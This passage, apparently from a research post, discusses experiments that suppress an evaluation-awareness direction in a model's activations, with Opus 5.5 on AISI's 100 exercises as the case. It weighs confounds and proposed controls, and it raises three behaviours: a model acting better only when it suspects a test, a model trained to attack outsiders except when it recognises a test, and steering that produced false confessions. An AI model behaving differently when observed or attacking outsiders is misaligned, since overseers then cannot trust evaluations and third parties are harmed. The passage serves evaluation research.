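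Both results are hard to interpret because it isn't certain what the researchers suppressed. Texts that look like tests also contain more temptations, implausible details and situations that call for caution than ordinary texts do. A direction computed from them may capture some of that caution. If so, suppressing it could make a model behave worse even if its beliefs about the test stayed the same. Honesty steering had a similar side effect in *AuditBench*, where it led to false confessions.

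A small change in behaviour is also ambiguous. It may mean that the model behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, or that the suspicion remains elsewhere in the activations. The probe for Python code similarly kept working after researchers removed what the Jacobian lens reads.

Some checks would reduce these doubts. Researchers can push the activations equally far in random directions to measure how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model in general. They can also ask the altered model what it thinks the exercise is for, to see whether its stated suspicion has fallen, although the intervention might affect only what it says. A more demanding check is to train a model to attack outsiders except when it recognises a test, then see whether suppression brings out the attacks. If it doesn't, good behaviour under suppression isn't reassuring evidence about other models.

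With those checks in place, the experiment could be run on AISI's 100 exercises. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked after suppression, AISI's explanation would be much weaker. If its attack rate rose towards 60% while random changes had no such effect, Anthropic's explanation would be much weaker. AISI's published analysis uses the models' behaviour, answers and reasoning text, but this experiment requires the weights, so Anthropic or an outside group it gives access to would probably have to run it.
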